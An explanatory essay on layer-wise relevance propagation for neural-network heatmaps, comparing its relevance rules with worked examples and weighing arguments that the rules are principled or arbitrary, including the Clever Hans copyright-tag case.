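# Are the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation arbitrary, and do its maps show how a network decides?

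## How layer-wise relevance propagation works and what a faithful map would be

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat". LRP gives every pixel a number, called its relevance, which is positive if the pixel counted towards "cat" and negative if it counted against. The numbers add up, at least roughly, to the network's score for "cat". Drawn as colours over the photograph, they make a heatmap, or relevance map. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers have since extended it to networks that process text and other sequences, and to clustering, according to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a web page by the developers' own group at Fraunhofer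 HHI.

LRP has several formulas for dividing relevance, and they give different maps for the same network and the same photograph. Researchers disagree about whether there is any better reason than habit to choose one formula over another.

### The network being explained

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of brightness values. A first layer of units, called neurons, computes new numbers from these values, a second layer computes new numbers from those, and so on. Each neuron multiplies each input by the weight of that connection, adds up the products, and usually adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple function to the sum. In most of the networks relevant here, this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer.

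The network learns by adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the labels of the training examples. After training, the weights stay fixed. A larger input raises a neuron's value if the input's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The last layer has one neuron for each class the network can predict, and the value of the "cat" neuron is the score for "cat". A final step called softmax often turns the scores into probabilities, but LRP normally starts from the score before that step.

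Anyone who has the network can print out every weight and activation. But VGG-16, a popular image classifier, has 138 million weights (Samek, Arras and colleagues, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*), too many for a printout to explain anything. A heatmap compresses the calculation into one picture, which raises the question of what information it keeps.

### Dividing the score backward

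LRP runs the network forward to get the score and all the activations, then works backward. The score is the total relevance. The output neuron divides it among the neurons that feed it, each of those divides its portion among the neurons that feed it, and so on until the relevance reaches the pixels.

Bach and colleagues put two constraints on the procedure. The portions that a neuron passes down must add up to the relevance it holds, and the relevance of a neuron must be the sum of all the portions that reach it from above. Together these keep the total the same in every layer:

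score = total relevance of the top layer = … = total relevance of the pixels

This property is called conservation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to current in an electrical circuit. Whatever flows into a junction must flow out, so all the current that enters at one end arrives at the other.

The procedure can start from any class, including one the network rejected. In one of the original experiments, Bach and colleagues took a handwritten 2 and explained its score for "6". The lower part of the digit, which a 2 and a 6 roughly share, got positive relevance. The arc at the top, which a 6 doesn't have, got strongly negative relevance, and the score for "6" was negative overall.

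Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided. The inventors of LRP wrote that a division which conserves relevance need be neither unique nor meaningful. Their counterexample divides the score in proportion to the *size* of each contribution, ignoring its sign. This conserves relevance, but every input then appears to support whatever the network decided, which they thought unrealistic for most problems. They defined LRP as a set of constraints, and noted that "different algorithms with different resulting solutions may be admissible under these constraints". The definition has therefore allowed several rules since it was published in 2015.

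### One neuron, six rules

A single output neuron is enough to show how much the rules differ. Suppose it has three inputs, A = 1, B = 3 and C = 1, with weights 4, −1 and 1, and no bias. The contributions (input times weight) are 4, −3 and 1, which add up to 2. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output is 2 and there are 2 units of relevance to divide among the inputs.

In the formulas below, R is the neuron's relevance, aᵢ is an input, wᵢ is its weight, and zᵢ = aᵢwᵢ is its contribution. A superscript plus means that negative numbers are replaced with zero, a superscript minus means that positive numbers are replaced with zero, and Σ is a sum over all the inputs. In a full network, the relevance of an input that feeds several neurons is the sum of its shares from all of them.

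| Rule | Share of input i | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | R · zᵢ / Σz | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 0.5 | R · zᵢ / (Σz + ε) | 3.2 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| z+ | R · zᵢ⁺ / Σz⁺ | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| αβ, with α = 2, β = 1 | R · (α zᵢ⁺ / Σz⁺ − β zᵢ⁻ / Σz⁻) | 3.2 | −2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | R · aᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺) / Σa(w + γw⁺) | 2.29 | −0.86 | 0.57 | 2 |
| w² | R · wᵢ² / Σw² | 1.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2 |

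LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions, and here it returns the contributions themselves. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the rule divides by a number close to zero, and the shares can grow without limit.

LRP-ε repairs this by adding a small term ε to the denominator (or subtracting it when the sum is negative). Some relevance disappears as a result, 0.4 of the 2 units in the table, so LRP-ε slightly breaks the conservation law by design. The table's ε of 0.5 is exaggerated to make the loss visible; Samek and colleagues use 0.001 in one of their experiments. Relevance is also lost under LRP-0 when there is a bias, because the bias contributes to the sum and takes a share that no input gets.

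The z+ rule counts only positive contributions, so A and C divide all the relevance between them in the ratio 4 to 1. The αβ rule weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 to keep the total unchanged. (The 2015 paper has the same rule with a plus sign in the formula and α + β = 1.) At α = 1 and β = 0 it is the z+ rule. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) added the γ rule, which multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and then proceeds like LRP-0. At γ = 0 it is the same as LRP-0. At γ = 10 the neuron's shares are about 1.69, −0.12 and 0.42, which is close to the z+ row.

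Unlike the other rules in the table, the w² rule uses the weights and ignores the inputs, so an input of zero would still get a share of the relevance. The developers reserve this rule for the first layer of a network, where the inputs can be any real numbers. The table includes it to compare formulas, not to recommend it for neurons in deeper layers.

In column B, three units at a weight of −1 lowered the sum. LRP-0 gives B its full negative contribution as relevance, while LRP-ε, α2β1 and the γ rule give it a smaller negative relevance. The z+ rule gives B zero relevance, and the w² rule gives it a small positive relevance. Five of the six rows conserve relevance exactly, so we can't use conservation to choose among those five. Bach and colleagues mention another possible constraint, that the larger of two positive contributions should get at least as large a share. All six rows satisfy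 it, but it doesn't apply to B, whose contribution is negative.

Whether B counted for or against the output depends on what its actual value is compared with. B's value of 3 lowers the output from 5 to 2 compared with B = 0, but raises it from 0 to 2 compared with B = 5. For one neuron, it is reasonable to call LRP-0 correct and the other rules distortions. But a rule that gives B a little positive relevance may reflect a different comparison, and we would want to know which one and why it matters.

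People rarely use the same rule in every layer. In a standard example, Samek and colleagues explain how a network recognises a rooster by applying LRP-ε in the upper layers and the z+ rule in the lower ones. Such combinations, called composites, multiply the options because the user has to choose a rule for each layer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats each of these rules as a design choice that the user should justify.

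### Faithful and plausible

Choosing one rule over another is presumably justified if it gives truer maps. This property is usually called faithfulness, and the standard discussion of it comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Samek and colleagues recall an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the tag and look absurd, while a map that highlighted the horse would be convincing but wrong.

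Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the program actually made the prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could recognise the right explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one.

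Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. They give the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting had no connection to how the model worked.

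This matters for LRP because people easily find heatmaps appealing. Some of the early evidence concerned plausibility. Bach and colleagues compared their maps for handwritten digits with the places where each digit usually has ink, and presented the match as a sign that the maps were plausible.

Samek and colleagues, who are among the method's developers, require a faithful map to pick out the features the model actually uses. They list three measurable aspects: relevance should add up to the output, it should depend on both the input and the model's use of it, and its sign should be meaningful. For a purely linear model, input times weight satisfies all three. On the example neuron, however, the z+ rule cannot express evidence against the output, and the w² rule ignores the input. Either rule may still be justified in a deep network by its effect on the whole map, but someone has to show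 that it is. Samek and colleagues also grant that there is no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation.

None has turned up since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so perfect faithfulness is impossible and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the right way to ask about LRP rules too, although it means that a single failure is weaker evidence against a rule than it appears.

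### Faithful to what?

The phrase "the model's reasoning process" is part of the trouble because it can mean more than one thing. A map could be faithful to the network's input-output behaviour, to the computation inside the network, or to the data and the world they come from.

Take behaviour first. Here a map is good if it tells you how the output depends on the inputs, whatever happens in between. One can check this for the example neuron by setting each input to zero in turn. Without A the sum is −2, ReLU makes that 0, and the output has fallen by 2. Without B it rises by 3. Without C it falls by 1. Written as relevance, that would be 2, −3 and 1, which is close to LRP-0 but not the same, and adds up to 0. No rule that conserves relevance could produce these numbers, because its shares have to add up to 2. (And zero was only one possible replacement value, as the case of B = 5 showed.)

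Showing a network's internal computation is a different goal from showing its behaviour, because very different calculations can produce the same behaviour. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that this is common in machine learning. Suppose one neuron computes 6A + C, another computes 2A + B, and an output neuron subtracts the second result from the first. For inputs that aren't negative, this network gives the same output as the example neuron. LRP-0 also gives the same map (4, −3, 1), but the z+ rule gives A and C about 1.71 and 0.29, instead of the 1.6 and 0.4 it gave them in the single neuron.

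If two networks make the same predictions but get different maps, whether that is a defect depends on what a map should be faithful to. If it should be faithful to behaviour, the difference is clearly a defect. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, and by that standard a method fails if it explains two such models differently. If a map should be faithful to the computation, the difference alone is not a defect, because the two networks compute differently and different maps might be correct. One would then have to show that the change in the map corresponds to the change in the computation, which is harder than showing that the map changed.

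Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name both standards. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model's internal mechanism step by step, so that the intermediate values it gives for each layer are close to the model's actual activations. No relevance map could meet the explanatory standard, taken literally, because a map is a list of shares and can't be run to produce activations.

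LRP's developers haven't always described its goal in the same way. Montavon and colleagues said in 2017 that they sought a "functional understanding" of a network's behaviour and were not trying to explain its inner workings. Fraunhofer HHI describes the backward pass as "following the neural pathways involved in the final prediction", which sounds much more like a claim about the inner workings. LRP uses the network's internal weights and activations, but that doesn't guarantee that its output describes what they do.

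Third, a map could be faithful to the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied this with a different method, Shapley values, which divides an output among the inputs by averaging what each one adds as the inputs become known one at a time. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, and deliberately left out body mass index. One version of Shapley values gave body mass index no credit. Another version, which accounts for correlations in the data, gave it some credit even though the model never used it.

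Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. People refused a loan want to know what that particular model responded to, and in a test on real loan data, the version that ignores correlations was much better at finding changes that lowered the predicted risk. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to understand the biology and has little interest in the model. In a simulation where the response depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the version that uses correlations identified more of the 40.

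LRP uses the weights and activations of one network on one input, so its maps concern the model rather than the world. A map that highlights a gene or a region of a medical scan is evidence about biology only if there is separate reason to think the network learned the biology. A map can also look wrong to an expert because the network is wrong, which is when a faithful map is most needed.

### Three views of the rules

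The first view is that the rules are principled because each follows from stated assumptions about a neuron's inputs, through a theory called deep Taylor decomposition. More recently, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) derives several rules from a single optimisation problem, in which choosing a rule means choosing a reference to stay close to. Critics answer that the rules are arbitrary because conservation admits far too many of them and the assumptions or reference are themselves freely chosen. Others hold that LRP is essentially a variant of the gradient, because on ordinary ReLU networks LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input (each input multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with it) and the other rules modify that calculation.

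## The case that the rules are principled

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), LRP's developers Montavon, Bach and colleagues conceded that the original choice of rules had been "mainly heuristic and lacked a strong theoretical justification". To provide that justification, they introduced deep Taylor decomposition, which derives a rule by comparing a neuron's actual input with a reference input at which the neuron is switched off. Given the reference input, the rule follows by calculation.

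### A root point for one neuron

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function by taking its value at a reference point and adding one term for each input. Each term is the function's slope for that input at the reference point, multiplied by the difference between the input's actual and reference values. This term can serve as the input's relevance. If the function is zero at the reference point, which is then called a root point, the terms have to account for the whole output.

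For most functions the terms leave a remainder, because the slopes change from point to point. A ReLU neuron leaves none while it is switched on, because its output is the weighted sum plus the bias, and the slope for input i is the weight wᵢ. Its root points are the inputs at which this sum reaches zero. The example neuron (inputs 1, 3 and 1, weights 4, −1 and 1, output 2) has infinitely many, because any values with 4A − B + C = 0 qualify.

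To pick a root point, Montavon and colleagues start from the actual input and move along a search direction v until the output reaches zero. The rule follows in three steps.

1. Moving every input back by t · vᵢ lowers the weighted sum by t · Σvw.
2. The sum has to fall by the whole output R, so t = R / Σvw.
3. Input i has then moved by R · vᵢ / Σvw, and multiplying this by the slope wᵢ gives its share.

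share of input i = R · vᵢwᵢ / Σvw

The shares add up to R for any search direction, provided Σvw isn't zero, so conservation holds whichever direction is chosen. The rules differ in the direction of the search. In the table, aᵢ is again the actual value of input i.

| Rule | Direction vᵢ | Root point (A, B, C) | Shares (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | aᵢ | 0, 0, 0 | 4, −3, 1 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | 2aᵢ if the weight is positive, otherwise aᵢ | 0.43, 2.14, 0.43 | 2.29, −0.86, 0.57 |
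| z+ | aᵢ if the weight is positive, otherwise 0 | 0.6, 3, 0.6 | 1.6, 0, 0.4 |
| w² | wᵢ | 0.56, 3.11, 0.89 | 1.78, 0.11, 0.11 |

The root points explain the puzzling treatment of input B, which lowers the sum. LRP-0 compares the actual input with one where everything is absent, so B's presence counts fully against the output. The z+ rule identifies what switched the neuron on despite B. B is 3 at its root point too, so B gets no relevance. Under the w² rule, B is slightly higher at the root point than its actual value of 3, so its lower actual value counts slightly in favour of the output.

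LRP-ε fits the same scheme with a reference point that is not quite a root. With ε = 0.5, the reference point is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), where the neuron still outputs 0.4, which equals the relevance the rule loses. According to Samek and colleagues, the αβ rule has such a derivation only in the special case of the z+ rule.

### Letting the inputs choose the rule

If any direction for finding the root point were as good as any other, the theory would only replace an arbitrary choice of rule with an arbitrary choice of direction. Montavon and colleagues wanted the root point to be close to the actual input and to be an input that could occur, and they expected the permitted range of inputs to determine the rule.

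Where inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root lies along the direction of the weights, which gives the w² rule. But most neurons in a ReLU network receive the outputs of other ReLU neurons, which are never negative. Suppose the example neuron had a fourth input D, with a value of 0 and a weight of 2. At the root point used by the w² rule, D would be −0.18, a value the layer below cannot produce. The rule would also give D 0.36 units of relevance, although D was inactive.

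For such layers the search therefore runs from the actual input towards the point where every input with a positive weight is zero and the others keep their values. No input turns negative on this path. Only negative contributions remain at the far end, so the neuron's output must reach zero somewhere on the path. This search yields the z+ rule, which assigns no relevance to D.

Pixels are a third case because they have a minimum and a maximum. For them, the search moves toward the corner of the permitted range where inputs with positive weights are at their minimum and those with negative weights are at their maximum. This gives the "box" rule, written zᴮ. If the example's inputs could range from 0 to 5, the rule would give A, B and C about 1.14, 0.57 and 0.29.

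On this account, users have almost no choice, because the first layer gets the w² or the box rule, depending on the data, and every later layer gets the z+ rule. The path to the origin, which yields LRP-0, also avoids negative inputs, so Montavon and colleagues need a further assumption to rule LRP-0 out. They require that no relevance be negative, which they acknowledge amounts to assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. For a class of one-layer networks with no positive biases, they prove that the w², z+ and box rules all conserve relevance and keep it nonnegative.

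Deeper networks need an approximation, because the relevance to be divided at a hidden neuron depends on everything above it and not only on the neuron's own inputs. The theory treats this relevance as the neuron's activation times a constant. This is exactly true for the output neuron, where the constant is 1. In lower layers, the factor that multiplies the activation comes from sums over many neurons, so changing a few activations should barely change it. If we accept that, the same derivation applies at each lower layer. Samek and colleagues extend the argument to LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ rule. Critics dispute the argument, which relies on treating changes in that factor as negligible.

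### Why not expand the whole network?

Montavon and colleagues compared neuron-by-neuron expansion with a simpler method, which treats the whole network as one function and expands it once around a single root point. They used a small network that had to output 100 if a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 appeared next to a distractor digit, and 0 otherwise. With a single expansion around a nearby root, total relevance differed from the output by 24.5 points on average. With neuron-by-neuron expansion, the two matched. The algebra guarantees this match, so the comparison shows that the single expansion went wrong but not that the neuron-by-neuron maps were faithful.

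One reason for the failure is that finding the nearest root in a large network takes a slow search that may not succeed. Another is that the root it finds may be a bad one. For a photograph of a cat, we would like the root to be the same photograph without the cat. But networks behave erratically on images slightly unlike those they learned from, and a tiny, meaningless change can be enough to reduce the score to zero. Such adversarial points are close to the photograph and easy to reach. An expansion around one of them would explain the difference between two pictures that look the same to us, and the map would look like noise.

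In a ReLU network without biases, it is easy to find a root near zero, because shrinking all the inputs towards zero shrinks the output in proportion. Montavon and colleagues showed in their 2017 tutorial that expanding there gives gradient × input, with no relevance lost. Samek and colleagues object that this reference point is too far from the actual picture and causes spurious negative relevance. The map also depends on the slope at a single point, and in deep networks the slopes can change almost at random between similar inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients.

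A single neuron has none of these problems, since a formula gives its root point and its slopes stay fixed while it is on. But working neuron by neuron isn't enough to avoid shattered gradients, because using LRP-0 in every layer gives the gradient × input map again. The improvement has to come from other rules, with root points closer to the data.

### Different rules in different layers

The recommendations in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the overview that introduced the γ rule, therefore vary by layer. Samek and colleagues explain that LRP-0 follows the function and its gradient closely, which is fine for the last layer or two, where the function being explained is still simple. A little further down they prefer LRP-ε, which absorbs most of the relevance of neurons whose contributions almost cancel, and so passes less noise to the layers below. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the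 documentation for a package in the programming language Julia, describes the same custom of using LRP-0 in the upper layers and LRP-ε in the middle ones.

The lower layers of an image classifier are mostly convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position. When many such layers are stacked, it is hard to say whether a single pixel helped or hurt. Samek and colleagues think it more practical to give relevance to groups of pixels, and rules that favour positive contributions, such as the γ and αβ rules, do this. The γ rule's root point is also closer to the actual input than LRP-0's, at a distance of about 1.2 compared with 3.3 for the example neuron. The pixels themselves get the box or w² rule because their values may be negative.

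This view has some outside support. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, makes maps more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values, which come from a different theory. The closer match is an empirical finding and does not follow from the derivation of the γ rule.

By 2019 most users were combining rules in roughly this way, but they judged the results by eye. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) were the first to measure the benefit, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. Their composite used LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron takes input from the whole layer below, and the αβ rule (α = 1 or 2) in the convolutional layers. In some versions the first layer used the "flat" rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among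 its inputs.

They scored each map by how much of its positive relevance fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. A second version corrects for the size of the box, so that a map that spreads relevance evenly over the image scores 1. They tested the network VGG-16 on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the smaller CaffeNet on about 10,000 from another collection, Pascal VOC.

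| Rules used | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| αβ in every layer, α = 2 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| z+ in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |

LRP-0 did much worse on the deeper network, as expected if shattered gradients were the problem. The αβ rule was weaker on Pascal VOC, whose pictures often contain several kinds of object, and it tended to mark all of them. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the single-rule maps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" highlighted nearly the same places, while the composite maps separated the two animals.

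The size of the gain depends on how it is measured. Without the correction for box size, the best composite put 71.4% of positive relevance inside the box on ImageNet, compared with 70.6% for the αβ rule with α = 2 and 54.7% for an even spread. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that combining rules matters more than tuning their parameters. On ImageNet, though, raising α from 1 to 2 within the composite increased the corrected score by about 0.2, about as much as switching from the αβ rule in every layer to the composite.

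Comparing a map with a box around the object tests the map's faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this assumption by covering either the object or its surroundings with average pixel values. Covering the object lowered the class score more sharply than covering the surroundings, so the assumption is reasonable on average. It could still be false for a particular class, and then the most faithful map would do poorly on the box test.

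### Choosing a rule by measurement

The best composite in the table uses the αβ rule with α = 2 and the flat rule, neither of which is derived from deep Taylor decomposition. The case for this composite is empirical, as Samek and colleagues openly accept. When a task has an objective measure of explanation quality, they advise trying various combinations of rules and parameters and keeping the best.

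People settle most design questions in machine learning by testing the options. To choose the number of layers in a network, for example, engineers don't derive it from first principles. They train several versions and keep the one that performs best on data held back from training, and we don't usually call the result arbitrary. From this point of view, LRP's many rules are useful because they let people adapt the method to more kinds of network. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) takes this approach and searches systematically through the many possible settings.

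On this view, it also makes sense that different rules work best for different tasks. Samek and colleagues report that LRP-ε worked well on a text classifier. For a network that answers questions about pictures, they used the z+ rule throughout the part that processes the image, because it had outperformed a composite in earlier tests. They suggest trying the z+ rule first in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no parameter to set.

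The argument is sound, but it depends on a good measure. Engineers compare classifiers by counting correct answers on new examples, which is close to what they want from a classifier. They can't score maps this way because nobody has a set of known correct explanations for real photographs. A substitute such as the box score can reward maps for looking right. Small changes to the measure can also change which composite scores best. On Pascal VOC, the composite with α = 2 and a flat first layer had the best score after the correction for box size. Without the correction, the composite with α = 1 and no flat layer came first, with 53.9% of positive relevance inside the box against 53.2%. Choosing rules by measurement is only as principled as the measure, and it helps little if the user picks the measure after seeing the maps.

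### The horse and the copyright tag

The best practical evidence for LRP doesn't depend on any such score. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers that both did very well on the standard Pascal VOC test. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image in a long list of numbers. (Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading the body language of its examiner.)

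For pictures of horses, the neural network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the other classifier's relevance was mostly on the copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed this in a collection of almost 10,000 images, and the accuracy figures did not reveal it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" and left the neural network's virtually unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly recognised as a car, changed its answer to "horse". These results confirmed, without relying on LRP, that the tag influenced the classifier's decisions, as the map had suggested.

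They found a second case in the neural network. The network accepted only square pictures, so others were padded at the edges. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 classes without spotting this, and found it only after a program grouped the maps by similarity. Changing how they padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, scaled the search up to ImageNet and also looked at collections of faces and skin lesions. They then reduced the models' reliance on such shortcuts, for instance by adding the misleading feature to training pictures of every class so that it no longer indicated the class.

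These cases show that LRP can direct people to something true and important that they had missed, which is valuable whatever one thinks of the theory. But researchers chose to report these successes, so they don't show that LRP's maps are right in general. We can't tell from them how many other suspicious maps led to no discovery, or how many shortcuts left no visible trace in a map.

They are also weak evidence for the rules derived above. The horse classifier was not a ReLU network, so the derivation from a ReLU neuron doesn't apply to it. According to the supplement to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), the paper that first reported the tag, the first step in dividing the relevance gives each number in the Fisher vector its own contribution to a sum, plus an equal part of the bias. Many ways of dividing the relevance further would probably still have made the corner with the tag stand out.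 Cutting out the tag shows that it mattered a great deal, but not whether it should have received 60% or 80% of the relevance, and the rules differ over amounts like these.

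## The case that the rules are arbitrary

If one rule gives the copyright tag 60% of the relevance and another gives it 80%, critics say there is no reason apart from custom to believe either figure. People who use LRP often partly agree. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023), which concerns networks that learn to reconstruct their own input, describes LRP rules as typically heuristic, though deep Taylor decomposition can account for some of them.

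### What conservation leaves open

Conservation is a weak constraint. For the example neuron (A = 1, B = 3 and C = 1, with weights 4, −1 and 1), any three numbers that add up to 2 satisfy it.

Shapley values, which average what each input adds, have a much stronger claim. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a total satisfies four conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods like LRP, set them out:

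- The shares add up to the total.
- Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same share.
- An input that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- When we add two outputs together, an input's share of the sum is the sum of its two shares.

The proof breaks any problem into simple ones. In each simple problem, a particular group of inputs produces one unit if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. The first three conditions force an equal split within the group, and the fourth lets us add up the answers, so only one set of values meets all four conditions. For the example neuron, with absent inputs set to zero, the Shapley values are about 2.83, −1.67 and 0.83. None of the six LRP rules compared earlier gives these numbers.

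No such theorem supports LRP. *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) makes this point about the theory meant to justify the rules.

Defenders of LRP can reply that Shapley values also depend on a choice, because Shapley's theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Compared with a reference where both inputs are 0, each gets half the credit. If only the second input is 0 in the reference, it gets all the credit. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

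I don't think the two kinds of freedom are equal, though. A doctor or a loan officer can have an opinion about what an absent input means. An LRP user has to choose a rule for every layer, and few people have opinions about hidden neurons. Choosing among three rules for each of VGG-16's sixteen weight layers gives about 43 million possible composites, before the user sets any parameters.

Shapley's conditions can also be applied to a single neuron's weighted sum, before the ReLU. If absent inputs are set to zero, each input always adds the same amount to the sum, so the shares are 4, −3 and 1, the same as under LRP-0. LRP-0 therefore has the best formal justification of the rules, but it did worst on ImageNet when Kohlbrenner and colleagues scored maps against boxes around the objects. The developers moved away from it in the lower layers for practical reasons. They may have been right to,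 but Shapley's conditions don't support the change.

### Too many root points

Montavon and colleagues meant deep Taylor decomposition to supply the missing constraint on the rules. They hoped that the permitted range of the inputs would determine the root point, but Sixt and Landgraf argue that this range doesn't narrow the choice to one.

In the example neuron, any division of the 2 units of relevance can be produced by expanding at some root point. That point is found by moving each input back by its share of the relevance divided by its weight. For instance, raising B from 3 to 5 makes the sum 4 − 5 + 1 = 0, and expanding there gives B all the relevance, even though B is the only input that lowered the output. This root has no negative inputs, produces no negative relevance, and is closer to the actual input than LRP-0's root. If inputs and relevance must be nonnegative, every division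 that gives C at most 1 unit is still allowed.

Requiring the *nearest* permitted root would make the choice unique. For this neuron, that is the root of the w² rule, which is 0.47 from the actual input, while the z+ root is 0.57 away. If we add an inactive fourth input, the nearest permitted root leaves that input at zero. So if we chose strictly by closeness and a realistic range, we would not use the z+ rule for this hidden neuron. The z+ rule has a simple formula that always gives a permitted root when the bias isn't positive, which is a good engineering reason to use it but has little to do with whether the map is true.

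Sixt and Landgraf also point out that the developers first advised using the z+ rule almost everywhere and later advised a mixture of rules. The theory accommodated both. They quote the 2019 overview's suggestion to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him", which is advice about plausibility. Following it may well produce maps that people like, but it doesn't help them determine which map is faithful.

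### When the slope changes on the way

Sixt and Landgraf make the more basic objection that the expansions often aren't valid. A ReLU network is linear in patches, called linear regions. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output changes at a constant rate, but when one does switch, the rate usually changes. A first-order expansion applies the slope at the root point all the way to the actual input, so it is guaranteed to be exact only if both points lie in the same region.

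Suppose a network has one input A and adds the outputs of two hidden neurons, ReLU(A) and ReLU(A − 2). At A = 3 the output is 3 + 1 = 4 and the slope is 2. The nearest root, where the output is zero, is A = 0. Just above it only the first neuron is on, so the slope is 1. Multiplying the distance of 3 by the slope near the root gives 3, and multiplying it by the slope at A = 3 gives 6, but the output is 4. The region containing A = 3 has no root, because the output doesn't fall below 2 there.

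Expanding each neuron separately fixes this. The first neuron has its root at 0 and the second at 2, so they contribute 3 and 1, which add up to 4. This made the theory look promising. But we can insert another neuron, h = ReLU(A), between A and the other two without changing the function the network computes. Now h holds all 4 units of relevance, and as A changes, the relevance of h follows the same bent line as the whole network's output. To pass that relevance down to A, we have to expand the bent line, so the original problem returns.

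Sixt and Landgraf prove a general version of this. The relevance at any layer bends where the network above it bends, so expanding layer by layer cannot enlarge the region in which root points are allowed. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the problem by assuming that relevance is activation times a constant, which for h would be 4/3. This gives the correct total, but the network's slope is not 4/3 anywhere.

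To test whether the rules pick root points in the right region, they built an untrained network with three layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. They gave it random weights and no positive biases, as Montavon and colleagues had recommended. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they calculated the root points each rule implies and compared the network's slopes at the root point with its slopes at the actual input. The theory requires them to match every time. For the γ rule with γ = 1, the slopes matched in 38.7% of cases. LRP-0, the w² rule and the z+ rule also fell short of 100%. In 13.85% of cases, the γ rule's root point gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so comparing the two could not explain the output.

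A small untrained network can serve as a counterexample to a claim that is supposed to hold for all networks, and Sixt and Landgraf say this is all they wanted from it. We can't use it to estimate how often the rules miss the right region in a trained classifier of photographs. They expect the problem to be worse there, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. That seems likely to me, but they argue for it without measuring it.

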